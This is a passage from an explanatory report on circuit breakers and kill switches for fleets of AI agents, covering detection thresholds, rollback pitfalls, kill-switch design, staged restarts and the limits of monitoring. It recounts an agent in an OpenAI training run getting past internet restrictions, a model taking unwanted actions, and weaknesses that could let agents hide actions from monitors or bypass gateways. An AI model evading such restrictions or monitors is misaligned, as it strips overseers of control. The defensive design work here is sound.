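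No single statistic is best for every fault. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) compared six methods on 100 simulated data streams. Some were fastest when very few streams changed, while another became more competitive as more streams changed. They suggest running one detector for each kind of change in parallel. For a fleet, this would be one detector using the pooled mean and another using the sum of squares. The maximum adds little because the demotion rules already cover each function.

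The sum of squares, $Q$, has two weaknesses. First, it rises when functions improve, so if errors fell to 1% in all 40 functions, $Q$ would average about 61. Somebody should therefore check the direction of the change before the firm restricts anything, or the rule should exclude functions that improved. Second, $Q$ depends on accurate baselines. If the firm's figure for each function's normal error count is off by one in either direction, $Q$ is about 10 too high every day.

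### Counting demotions

The simplest rule trips when three or more functions lose their autonomy in the same week. Suppose each of the 40 functions has a 1% chance per week of a false demotion. If these are independent, the chance of three or more is

$$P(N \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{40}{j}\,0.01^j\,0.99^{40-j} \approx 0.0075$$

That is one false trip in about 133 weeks, or some two and a half years, which most firms could live with.

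But false demotions may well cluster, because a busy week might bring unusual requests and tired auditors to every function. Suppose the chance of a false demotion is 10% per function in 5% of weeks and about 0.5% in the rest, keeping the average at about 1%. Three or more false demotions then coincide in about 4% of weeks, or once every six months. Raising the limit to four hardly helps. If false demotions were independent across functions, the higher limit would lengthen the gap between false trips from two and a half years to about 28 years, but with these busy weeks it lengthens the gap only from 25 weeks to 35.

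Different methods can also fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of three classifiers that combined different learning methods, in which joint errors were 3.5 times as common as independence would predict. That number doesn't carry over to a fleet of language models, because the classifiers were older kinds of machine learning and the study measured errors rather than demotions. A firm can get a better number by counting the weeks in its own log that had three or more demotions but no update. Comparing demotions in functions that run on another model also helps, because a busy week should raise them there too.

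### Setting the threshold from costs

A false trip costs money, since customers wait and staff do work that the model would have done correctly. A late trip costs money because wrong decisions continue. Suppose the firm must decide at midday whether to trip now or wait until the evening, when the audits will have settled the question. Let $P$ be the probability that there is a real fault, $F$ the cost of a false trip and $D$ the cost of waiting if the fault is real. Tripping now is cheaper on average when

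$$P \cdot D > (1-P)\cdot F, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P > \frac{F}{F+D}$$

Suppose a wrong decision costs €50 and a false trip costs €30,000 (both figures are invented). If errors rise from 2% to 3%, causing 200 extra wrong decisions in half a day, waiting that long costs €10,000. The firm should trip the breaker if it is more than 75% sure the fault is real.

How sure it should be depends on the audit and on how likely a fault was beforehand. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the audit result if the fault is real, divided by its probability if nothing is wrong. For $k$ errors in $n$ decisions, it is

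$$LR = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

where $p_1$ is the error rate under the fault. Bayes' rule then says that the odds of a fault after the audit equal the odds before it times $LR$. Being 75% sure means odds of 3 to 1.

Suppose one update in 20 is bad, while a silent fault begins on one ordinary day in 1,000. For the odds of a fault to reach 3 to 1, the audit results must be 57 times as likely with a fault as without one after an update, and 2,997 times as likely on an ordinary day. By midday the firm has audited 4,000 decisions and expects 80 errors if there is no fault. The breaker would then trip at 109 errors after an update and at 118 on an ordinary day. If there is a fault, the lower limit has an 86% chance of catching it by midday, compared with 59% for the higher one. The lower limit would trip on about one healthy day in 1,000.

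A tighter threshold makes sense just after an update, because the same error count is stronger grounds for action when there is a plausible cause. The firm's estimate of how often updates are bad will be poor, but the threshold isn't very sensitive to it. The limit would be 111 errors with one bad update in 50, and 107 with one in ten. A breaker that only adds a few approvals can also act on weaker evidence than one that stops the fleet, because a false trip does less harm.

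The tighter limit can expire after about a week. One ordinary day's audit of 8,000 decisions practically rules out a rise to 3%. A rise to 2.25% is harder to rule out, but four ordinary days lower its probability from 5% to about 0.05%.

Albert Shiryaev gave the full mathematical version in the 1960s, working out the best rule when false alarms and days of delay are both penalized. As Halme and Koivunen explain, his rule recalculates the probability of a change after every observation and raises the alarm when that probability passes a fixed level. They also describe a variant for cases where each further day of delay does more harm than the last, which suits faults that spread from one function to others. The variant adds a constant to the evidence at each step, so the alarm comes sooner.

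### Adding up evidence over several days

A rule that checks each day separately ignores evidence from earlier days. If the error rate rises from 2% to 2.25%, the average number of errors in the pooled daily audit rises from 160 to 180, and a daily limit of 198 takes ten or eleven days to trip. The higher rate means 100 extra errors a day in total, so a firm might want to know sooner.

The *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for quality control, keeps a running total of the evidence. It works as follows:

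1. Choose the smallest decline worth detecting, here from 2% to 2.25%.
2. Each day, compute the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With 8,000 audited decisions this is about $0.1203k - 20.43$, which is positive when there are 170 or more errors.
3. Add it to the running total, and if the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Trip when the total exceeds a limit $b$.

In symbols, with $W_0 = 0$,

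$$W_t = \max\left(0,\ W_{t-1} + \log LR_t\right)$$

Halme and Koivunen show that with a limit of $b$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^b$ days if nothing changes and the days are independent. For an average of at least 1,000 days, $b$ should be about 6.9. The table shows an invented run with an update before the fourth day.

| Day | Errors found | Day's score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
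| 1 | 163 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 171 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 152 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 4 (after the update) | 178 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 186 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 169 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 191 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 177 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 183 | 1.6 | 7.8 (trip) |

The breaker trips on the sixth day after the update, although no single day came near 198 errors. Six days is about the average for a decline of this size. Without the reset to zero, a long good record before the update would build up a large negative total that the new errors would first have to cancel.

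A rapid signal, such as risky actions per minute, can briefly spike past its limit and then drop back. Stock exchanges deal with this by acting only when a price move lasts. According to *Stock market circuit breakers*, an official US page for investors, trading in a single share pauses for five minutes only if its price reaches the edge of its permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds. South Korea's "sidecar" rule for automated trading similarly applies when share-index futures have been down at least 5% for one minute, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

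### What stock exchanges learned about thresholds

The thresholds for US market-wide trading halts, now falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, took several attempts to get right. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator FINRA, describes their history. The first thresholds, set in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then 12% and 19% of its value. As the index grew, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. Even after the exchanges raised the lower threshold to 350 points, the first halt, in October 1997, came at a fall of only 4.54%, and a second halt that afternoon closed the market at about 7%. The exchanges then switched to percentages, of 10%, 20% and 30%. Those proved too high in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% within minutes without triggering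 a halt. The present levels date from 2012.

A firm can make the same mistake as its fleet grows. If the invented firm adds ten functions, its normal daily count rises to 200 errors. If it keeps its limit at 198, the breaker trips on about half of all days.

Under the present rules, the 7% halt has tripped on four days, March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. Three of the trips came within six minutes of the opening. The one on March 16 came after one second, before most of the S&P 500 shares had opened on their main exchange. The Working Group saw no need to change this. For a fleet, though, an early reading can be mostly noise. If the breaker trips at an error rate of 4% and checks after the first 100 audits of the day, four errors are enough to trip it, which happens by chance on 14% of mornings. Requiring a minimum sample before the breaker can trip prevents these false alarms.

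The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members included the exchanges that run the halts, and nobody could observe how the market would have behaved on those days without them. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, was less convinced that the halts were necessary. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* quotes him as seeing "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the data as the halts approached.

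In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) worry mainly about the *magnet effect*, in which traders who fear being locked in may sell before a halt and so push the market towards it. They derive the effect from a model and report that, as the model predicts, volatility and trading in S&P 500 futures rose when the market neared the threshold. China is the standard cautionary example. It introduced a 5% threshold in January 2016, but the breaker tripped on two of the first four days and China soon abolished it.

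Other evidence counts against a magnet effect. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders in March 2020 tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The Working Group argued that the index wasn't drawn to the 7% level in particular, since it kept falling after the halts. This argument seems weak, because the magnet effect concerns how fast the market falls before a halt, and the market can easily fall further afterwards. Whether the effect exists in the US market is still an open question, and it is more plausible where the threshold is tight.

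AI functions don't sell in panic, so this effect has no direct equivalent in a fleet, but the people involved might still act strategically. If the third demotion in a week restricts all 40 functions, the team whose function is third has a good reason to delay it. Demoting functions automatically and using auditors who don't work for the function's owner would remove most of that temptation.

Chen's advice to set thresholds relative to normal volatility carries over better. The circuit breaker for South Korea's main share index, KOSPI, trips at a fixed threshold, a fall of 8%. *South Korea’s Kospi Halts Trading After 8% Plunge; SK Hynix Slides 12%* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reported 13 trips since 2000, seven of them in 2026. *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported the year's tenth, on November 6. A fleet's circuit breaker with a fixed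 threshold could trip just as often if the fleet's inputs became more varied, even with nothing wrong in the model. Measuring in standard deviations helps if the firm updates them, but it shouldn't update them so readily that a slow decline is treated as normal. A separate fixed limit on total harm, such as 1,000 errors a day, guards against this.

### A breaker that detects only outages

Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes a similar breaker in Agentforce, the company's AI agent product. If 40% or more of the traffic to OpenAI fails within 60 seconds, Agentforce sends all of it to the equivalent model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The breaker resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. The threshold can be as high as 40% because Agentforce retries individual failed requests on Azure even when the breaker hasn't tripped.

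The rule specifies all that a trigger needs, which is a group (all traffic to one provider), a signal, a threshold and a window. But its signal is the error code of a failed request, so it would miss a bad update that made answers wrong without making requests fail. Salesforce says it also tracks indicators for each model to notice degradation early, but doesn't say what they are. The fallback is also limited, because an equivalent model may well share a fault in the weights. A firm needs this kind of breaker for outages and another, which relies on audits, for bad decisions.

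### Does one breaker hide where the fault lies?

Many engineers would object to a breaker that covers 40 functions. negiadventures' *Circuit Breakers for AI Agents That Touch Real Systems*, a post on a personal blog, calls a single global breaker the first mistake because it "hides the real failure domain" and blocks healthy paths. It suggests one breaker per model and per type of tool. AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers* similarly recommends a separate error threshold at each boundary between components, so a broken tool can go offline while the rest of the agent keeps working.

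The post's advice is right for faults confined to one component. If the payment system starts rejecting messages, a breaker on that connection stops the damage and shows engineers where the fault is. After a bad update, however, the failure domain is the shared model, so a breaker for each model version is much closer to the post's advice than to the global breaker it criticises. The firm should keep the narrower breakers too, just as stock exchanges use price bands for single shares alongside the market-wide halt.

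The breaker can avoid the loss of information by recording the model version, the signal that crossed the limit and the $z_i$ of every function when it trips. Engineers can then replay saved inputs to find the cause.

Blocking healthy functions is the more serious drawback, and the firm can't avoid it on the first day if the fault is small. Suppose an update raises errors to 3% in 20 functions and doesn't affect the other 20. The firm might try to exempt every function with four or fewer errors in its daily sample. That would keep about 13 of the 20 healthy functions running, but also about six of the 20 damaged ones. The daily samples are too noisy to show which functions are healthy, for the same reason that each function's own demotion rule misses the fault. After several days of audits, or a replay of enough saved cases, the firm can identify the healthy functions and release them.

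## What a tripped breaker does, and how a kill switch works

When an aggregate circuit breaker trips, the firm knows that errors have risen across many functions, but usually not why. Finding the cause can take days, so the automatic response has to make sense whatever the cause is. People can take more drastic action once they know more.

### Six responses

The firm can prepare six responses in advance. The table lists them roughly from the least disruptive to the most.

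| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the update, so that no more functions move to the new version | Any trip during a staged move | Functions already on the new version keep making errors |
| Roll back to the earlier version | A replay points to the update, and the old version is still available | The old version may not fit settings changed since |
| Take away tools whose effects nobody can undo | The cause is unknown | Payments and letters wait for a clerk |
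| Require approval for every decision | The fleet is small, or a rollback will take only an hour or two | Most firms have too few reviewers |
| Move the work to a fallback | The model will be unusable for days | The fallback may never have done the job |
| Stop all inference, so that no function gets any output | Agents are misusing their access, or nobody can tell what they are doing | All the work stops at once |

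Freezing the update has almost no downside. If the invented firm has moved ten of its 40 functions to a version that raises their error rate from 2% to 3%, those ten make 100 extra errors a day, and the freeze keeps that number from growing to 400. The freeze should also cover the firm's own changes, because an engineer who rewrites a prompt during an incident makes the cause harder to find. A freeze works only if the firm uses pinned versions rather than aliases.

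When the cause is unknown, the best automatic response is probably to take away the agents' tools for irreversible actions. This demotes every function at once, but only for those actions. Suppose 8% of the invented firm's decisions, or 3,200 a day, end in an irreversible action such as a bank payment or a posted letter. The firm has 4,000 reviews to spare, so clerks can check and carry out all 3,200 while the normal audits continue. At a 3% error rate, 96 of these decisions are wrong. With Srivastava and Sah's invented figures (85% of errors do harm without a review, 15% with one), review cuts the harmful errors from about 82 a day to about 14. The other 36,800 decisions still contain some 1,100 errors, but the firm can correct most of those later.

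The firm has to sort its tools beforehand by whether their actions can be reversed. This is difficult because a reversible action can trigger an irreversible one. For example, the firm can undo a change to a customer's status in a database, but it can't unsend a letter that another function sent because of that change.

Requiring approval for everything seems more cautious, but it would leave 28,000 of the invented firm's decisions waiting each day.

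The more a response costs when nothing is wrong, the surer the firm should be before using it. The earlier rule was to act when the probability of a real fault exceeds $F/(F+D)$, where $F$ is the cost of a false trip. If $D$ now stands for the harm that a particular response would prevent, the rule gives each response its own threshold (all costs here are invented):

- A freeze costs €500 and, if the other 30 functions were about to move, prevents €7,500 of harm in half a day. It is worth doing at any probability above 6%.
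- A full stop for half a day delays 20,000 decisions. At €5 per delay this costs €100,000. If it prevents €10,000 of harm, the firm should be 91% sure of the fault.
- If agents might be emptying a bank account with €1 million in it, the same full stop is worth it at 9%.

Whether a full stop is justified therefore depends heavily on how much damage the agents could do. A firm that waits until it is nearly certain in the third case will usually act too late.

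### When a rollback makes things worse

Iyer points out that rolling back a bad update may not restore the old behaviour when an outside company runs the model, because the company may also have changed its serving software.

A rollback can also do damage. The standard example is the 2012 loss at the trading firm Knight Capital. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, the firm had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. The software reused a setting that had once switched on a discontinued routine, which was still on the eighth server. When trading opened, the eighth server began sending large numbers of unintended orders. Knight's staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders kept arriving with the setting switched on, so those servers ran the old routine too, and the losses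 grew.

Knight's system was ordinary software, but a fleet of AI agents can fail the same way because firms adapt their prompts and programs to each model version. Suppose a new version writes amounts in cents, and the refund team changes its payment software to match. If the firm later rolls back only the model, the old version writes "40" for a €40 refund and the customer gets 40 cents.

The firm should save the model version, the software that reads its output, the prompts and the tool definitions as one package, and restore them together. It should also try the rollback on two or three functions before the rest. Knight could have removed the software from one server first and seen that the problem got worse.

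Iyer also recommends planning for teams that have already acted on the bad output. Rolling back a fraud-scoring function doesn't reopen the refund requests that another function refused because of its scores. To find those requests, the firm needs to log the model version behind each decision.

### What a kill switch needs

Products sold as kill switches vary a lot. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature for triggers that start an agent repeatedly on the same record. By default, it only sends warning emails. In its strictest mode, a daily check disables the trigger on the third consecutive day of excessive activity. This suits its purpose of preventing charges for pointless runs, but would be far too slow for a function that is paying wrong refunds.

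A kill switch for a fleet has to work without the agents' cooperation. TechTarget recommends putting it outside the agent's reasoning and prompts, and argues that an agent that can ignore a stop command will ignore it. That general claim is too strong, but the advice doesn't depend on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so an agent might fail to stop because it has lost track of the rule.

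OpenAI has since built a switch of this kind, called Control Room, for its own research. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, every job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with a central service whether that job may continue. After a stop order, the job's program can keep running, but it receives no more output from any model. The order takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay comes from stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed independent test results.

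A firm that rents its model can't change the provider's software, but it can send every request through a *gateway*, a program between its functions and the provider, and refuse requests there. This works only if no function has its own key to the provider, which would let it bypass the gateway. OpenAI has to guard against a similar bypass. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company constantly checks for models running outside its Control Room system.

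The firm also has to decide what happens when the gateway breaks. OpenAI blocks requests from its frontier research whenever Control Room is down, and TechTarget suggests switching agents to a locked or limited mode if they lose contact with the kill switch. Either approach is safer than letting agents run unsupervised, but it creates another component that all the functions share. If the gateway works 99.9% of the time, the fleet loses nearly nine hours a year to outages.

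A kill switch has to cancel an agent's keys and permissions as well as end its process, because scheduling software may restart the process within seconds, and another copy may hold the same access key. Some systems check a permission only when they issue it, so a pass that is valid for an hour can keep working for up to an hour after the firm cancels it. The invented firm makes 5,000 decisions an hour, so an hour-long pass could let as many as 5,000 through, compared with about 49 in 35 seconds.

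Backup routes can also defeat the switch. Many firms use software that sends requests to a second provider when the first stops responding. That software may treat a deliberate stop as an outage and move the whole fleet to the second provider, where the agents keep running.

A stop will also interrupt some jobs partway through. If the refund function has paid a customer but hasn't recorded the payment, it may pay again after the restart. If each payment has a unique number that is reused on a retry, the payment system can reject the duplicate. TechTarget suggests undoing interrupted transactions, which works for a database entry but not for a letter that has already been mailed.

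In *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI gives similar advice for a service that watches customers' agents and can stop a conversation. It tells developers not to retry blocked work automatically, to keep the records, and to have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The firm should also hold queued jobs and have someone remove any that are out of date, or customers will get reminders for bills they have since paid.

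Somebody then has to confirm that everything stopped. OpenAI warns that its system can register a block successfully without stopping the work. The system only sends an alert for some types of request, and it doesn't cover requests through the Chat Completions interface. A firm can check by watching payments, outgoing emails and database changes, which should all fall to zero. It can also send a test request from each function. If the gateway refuses 39 of the 40, the remaining function has a route nobody knew about.

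Each shift needs a named holder for the kill switch, and a deputy, who may use it without asking permission. The holder also needs to know they won't be blamed for a false alarm, because otherwise they will probably wait for more evidence before using the switch.

Finally, the firm has to rehearse shutdowns. TechTarget recommends controlled drills that measure the response time and check that the credentials stop working. A firm can run them on a few functions in a quiet hour. Drills are better at finding faults than at proving there are none. After 12 successful monthly drills, the firm can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than 22%.

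### The stop that took two and a half hours

On September 20, 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI had a monitor and staff on call, but stopping the run still took most of the morning. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the times from OpenAI's report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent gets an answer from outside |
| 10:02 | The monitor issues an alert at the highest priority |
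| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert |
| 12:34 | Staff end the run by hand |

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. It didn't, which caused confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set out a rule for such alerts. The alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the run should have ended by about 10:32, two hours before it did.

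The automatic stop was apparently very new. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* describes a September 2 letter in which OpenAI told members of Congress that its engineers were still developing automated shutdown. Eighteen days later, OpenAI expected a run to stop itself. Staff who expect an automatic stop may wait for it, and when an alert pages three teams, each may assume that another is dealing with it. It isn't clear that either caused the delay, but both are easy to prevent. The alert can show whether the run has stopped, and the rule can make one person responsible.

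For a sense of scale, the invented firm would make about 12,400 decisions in the 149 minutes between the acknowledgement and the stop.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and run more security tests. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

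The pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, fixed the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Training and internal use resumed on October 1 without internet access. OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23.

There is little outside confirmation. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

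### What a full stop costs

A full stop makes every function fail at the same moment, so it is itself a correlated failure. It causes delays rather than wrong decisions, but that difference may not matter much to customers waiting for money.

At the invented cost of €5 per delayed decision, stopping the fleet for a day costs €200,000. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the 400 extra errors cost €20,000 at €50 each, so stopping would cost ten times as much as it saves. The two costs are equal at 4,000 extra errors a day, or an error rate of 12%. Below that rate, the firm should normally choose a lighter response, unless some of the errors could be far more expensive than the average.

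People can do only a small part of the fleet's work. Making a decision from scratch takes longer than checking a proposed one. If it takes three times as long, staff who can review 12,000 decisions a day can make only 4,000, and another 36,000 join the queue every day. Clerks can manage even that many only if they still know the work. A firm that automated its refunds two years ago may have nobody left who remembers the exceptions, so clerks should decide some cases unaided every week. With 4,000 decisions a day, they can keep four functions going, which the firm should choose in advance.

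Fixed rules can handle some of the work. A rule might pay any refund under €20 to a customer with no earlier claims and leave all other refund requests in the queue.

Moving the fleet to another model sounds better, but it is usually slow. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Among those:

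- 70% said the change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering
- 36% said it took more than a month
- 13% said it took almost no effort
- 45% said that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the original model

Going back doesn't help if the original model failed. The survey didn't cover which parts needed the work, but Marshall's interviews suggest some reasons. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of Box, says engineers tailor their software to the model they started with. Ren Zhang of PayPal says a company that has trained a model further on its own examples has to repeat that training for each new model.

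These were mostly planned changes to systems that people wanted to keep at full quality. In an emergency, a firm might accept a worse model for a week and skip much of the work. But switching to an untested replacement is also a model update, made when staff have the least time to check it.

The best protection is to use the fallback before it is needed. If the invented firm sends 5% of each function's decisions to a second model, that model handles 50 a day per function, or 1,000 in a month of 20 working days. Those decisions are enough to find most formatting faults and any large drop in accuracy. The firm needs a second contract and a second set of prompts to maintain.

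OpenAI hasn't said how much its own pauses cost, but it says that meeting the stricter security standards it introduced after July brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

### Restarting in stages

A stopped model makes no errors, so an absence of errors after a stop is no evidence that anyone has fixed the fault. A breaker for bad decisions has to stay open until people have checked some real work, unlike a breaker for outages, which can reset itself.

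The restart needs more care if the firm uses a repaired version, which has no audit record, than if it goes back to the old one. The firm already has months of audits for the old version, so a short check that the whole package works is probably enough.

OpenAI restarted in stages after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20 OpenAI shut down the container service used for training, which runs programs in isolated packages. It also paused its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately, prioritizing safety research. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and gets scored) for its latest models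 intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and tested its safeguards on smaller runs first.

A separate pause earlier in the summer is closer to what a business would face. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that works on its own for very long periods, and the model took unwanted actions that the tests before its release had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better in long sessions and added a monitor that can pause a session. Then it replayed past cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged all the actions they still missed to be low in severity and restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

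This evidence is limited because OpenAI replayed only a small set of cases, gives no numbers and graded the results itself. It also concedes that a model may not repeat its behaviour in a replay. But any firm can build tests from its own failures, and those tests cover the errors that its old tests missed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers. A firm can likewise require a review before a model moves from one group of functions to the next. The invented firm might begin with four low-risk functions whose mistakes are easy to reverse, and have people approve every decision. The day's 4,000 decisions should contain about 80 errors if the error rate is back to 2%, and about 120 if it is still 3%. If the firm continues only when there are fewer than 100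 errors, it will hold back a healthy model less than 2% of the time and let a faulty one through about 3% of the time.

Each group that passes goes back to acting alone, with the usual 200 audits a day per function, and the next group starts under full approval. The number of reviewers sets the pace:

| Day | Functions acting alone | Functions under full approval | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
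| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8,800 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 10,400 |
| 4 | 20 | 7 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 27 | 5 | 10,400 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 | 10,400 |
| 7 | 36 | 4 | 11,200 |

The whole fleet acts without review again on the eighth day. Until then, the schedule occupies most of the reviewers, so they can do little of the work of the functions still waiting. If the delay is too expensive for a function, the firm can run it on the fallback.

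Even if the first four functions pass the first day, the later groups may still fail, because the firm chose those four for their low risk, not their similarity to the rest. The firm should therefore replay each function's saved inputs, including those that led to failures, before restarting that function.

Clearing the queue too quickly is another hazard. The model could probably process a day's 36,000 waiting decisions within hours, and the people waiting will want it to. If the error rate is still 3%, it would make about 1,080 wrong decisions before the first audit is finished. The firm should release the queue in small batches, with the irreversible actions last.

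Pressure to restart grows as work queues up, so the firm should set its restart criteria before any incident and not let anyone loosen them during one. One person should be able to stop the fleet, but restarting it should require two people, neither of them the manager whose targets suffer from the delay. If errors rise again, the functions go back to the first stage.

Some work, such as payroll on the last day of the month, can't wait that long. The firm can bring the function back early, but only to the level where it makes suggestions and clerks make every payment themselves.

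## What circuit breakers cannot prevent

A circuit breaker trips only after errors have happened, and some of those errors cannot be undone. For example, a bank may already have sent a payment, or an agent may have deleted records with no backup. In the invented firm, 8% of decisions lead to an irreversible action. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 3% in all 40 functions and the breaker trips at the end of the first day, the firm has made 400 extra errors, about 32 of them irreversible. Separate demotion rules would have taken about nine days to react and let through 288 irreversible errors. The breaker therefore prevents 256 of those, but only measures taken before the fault can reduce the first 32.

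### The floor on irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee extend their result on shared faults to acts that nobody can undo. In their Theorem 2.11, a shared fault occurs with probability $p$ in each period, and a share $g$ of the fleet is exposed to it. During the fault, each exposed agent does irreversible harm of size $\theta$ with probability $\phi$. At all other times, and for all other agents, that probability is only $\phi_0$. Prevention of strength $v$, between 0 and 1, removes that fraction of the increase. If $p \le 1-t$, the expected shortfall of the average harm in a large fleet approaches

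$$F(g,v) = \theta\phi_0 + \theta\, g\,(\phi-\phi_0)(1-v)\,\frac{p}{1-t}$$

The first term is the harm that occurs anyway. The second is the extra harm from the fault, and it falls only if the firm prevents the act (a higher $v$) or exposes fewer functions to the fault (a lower $g$). Neither fleet size nor monitoring appears in the formula.

Suppose one irreversible mistake costs €10,000, and a function makes one in 0.1% of normal periods and in 50% of periods with the fault. With $p = 0.01$ and $t = 0.95$, the floor is €1,008 per function if the whole fleet is exposed and the firm prevents none of the extra mistakes the fault causes. Halving the exposed share or preventing half of the extra mistakes lowers the floor to €509. Doing both lowers it to about €260.

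Monitoring does not appear in the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume that it acts only after the harm. The theorem relies on that assumption and is not evidence for it. The theorem also takes $p$ as given, although a firm can lower $p$ by testing updates before using them. If tests caught 95% of bad updates, the floor in the example would fall from €1,008 to about €60.

The exposed share can also grow without any decision by the firm. If agents can pass harmful requests to each other with branching ratio $\beta$, the share that ends up exposed is the solution $g'$ of

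$$g' = 1-(1-g)\,e^{-\beta g'}$$

If four of 40 functions are exposed at first, the number exposed rises to about seven with a branching ratio of 0.5 and to about 27 with a ratio of 1.5. Nagaraj and Lee therefore add a third measure for such fleets, a limit on which agents may address each other.

### Can a monitor stop an irreversible act?

Nagaraj and Lee also have a stronger result about controls that work while the agents are running. If a catastrophic act occurs at a constant rate $\Lambda$, the probability of at least one in a period of length $T$ is

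$$P = 1-e^{-\Lambda T}$$

and it is the same for every monitoring policy. At a rate of one act in ten years, for example, the probability over three years is 26%, however many monitors the firm buys. This follows directly from an assumption they call *commit exogeneity*, which is that nothing a monitor or controller does while the agents run can change the rate.

A breaker that stops a function does change the rate, because a stopped function can't send payments. Nagaraj and Lee answer that the act takes no time, so the controller detects it only after it is complete. They are right about the first act. If an agent deletes the only copy of the customer database, nothing the breaker does afterwards will bring it back. But a bad update usually causes a stream of smaller mistakes, and a breaker that reacts to the first ones prevents the later ones. This is why the invented firm's total fell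 from 288 to 32.

Requiring approval before an act breaks the assumption more directly, since a clerk can reject a wrong payment. Nagaraj and Lee concede this for a single agent. If review blocks the act with probability $b$, their bound is multiplied by $1-b$. Clerks who stop 85% of wrong payments would lower the €1,008 in the example to about €151. In a busy system, the remaining harm can still be large. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, which uses illustrative numbers, review alone leaves 6.6 catastrophic acts per 10,000 sessions, or 660 a year in a system that runs a million sessions a year.

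The firm can also delay the act. Suppose it holds every bank payment for 24 hours. If an update goes wrong on Monday and the breaker trips that evening, staff can still cancel Monday's wrong payments. The delay has to be longer than the time the firm needs to detect the fault and react. A day is enough for a rise to 3%, but a rise to 2.25% takes about six days to detect, and few customers would accept a week's wait for a refund. Deletions are easier to delay, because a system can hide a record immediately and erase it a month later.

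A monitor can also check too rarely to detect a problem in time. In Nagaraj and Lee's example of a trading agent, a growing position takes 20 seconds to reach its limit. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second detects the problem in about 3.5 seconds. By the same formula, one that checks every 30 seconds would need more than 17 minutes.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't replace prevention, but they count an enforced delay as prevention because it changes what the agents are able to do. That definition is reasonable, but it makes their conclusion easy to misread, because a delay without a monitor only postpones the wrong payments.

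A hard limit works without a monitor. Nagaraj and Lee point out that trading firms' order gateways reject any order above a cap. The invented firm's payment system could likewise reject any refund larger than the price of the order. That would stop the €4,000 refund caused by a new model version counting in cents, but not a €40 refund to a customer who wasn't entitled to it. Most hard limits cap the size of a mistake but prevent only some mistakes entirely.

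### Updating four functions first

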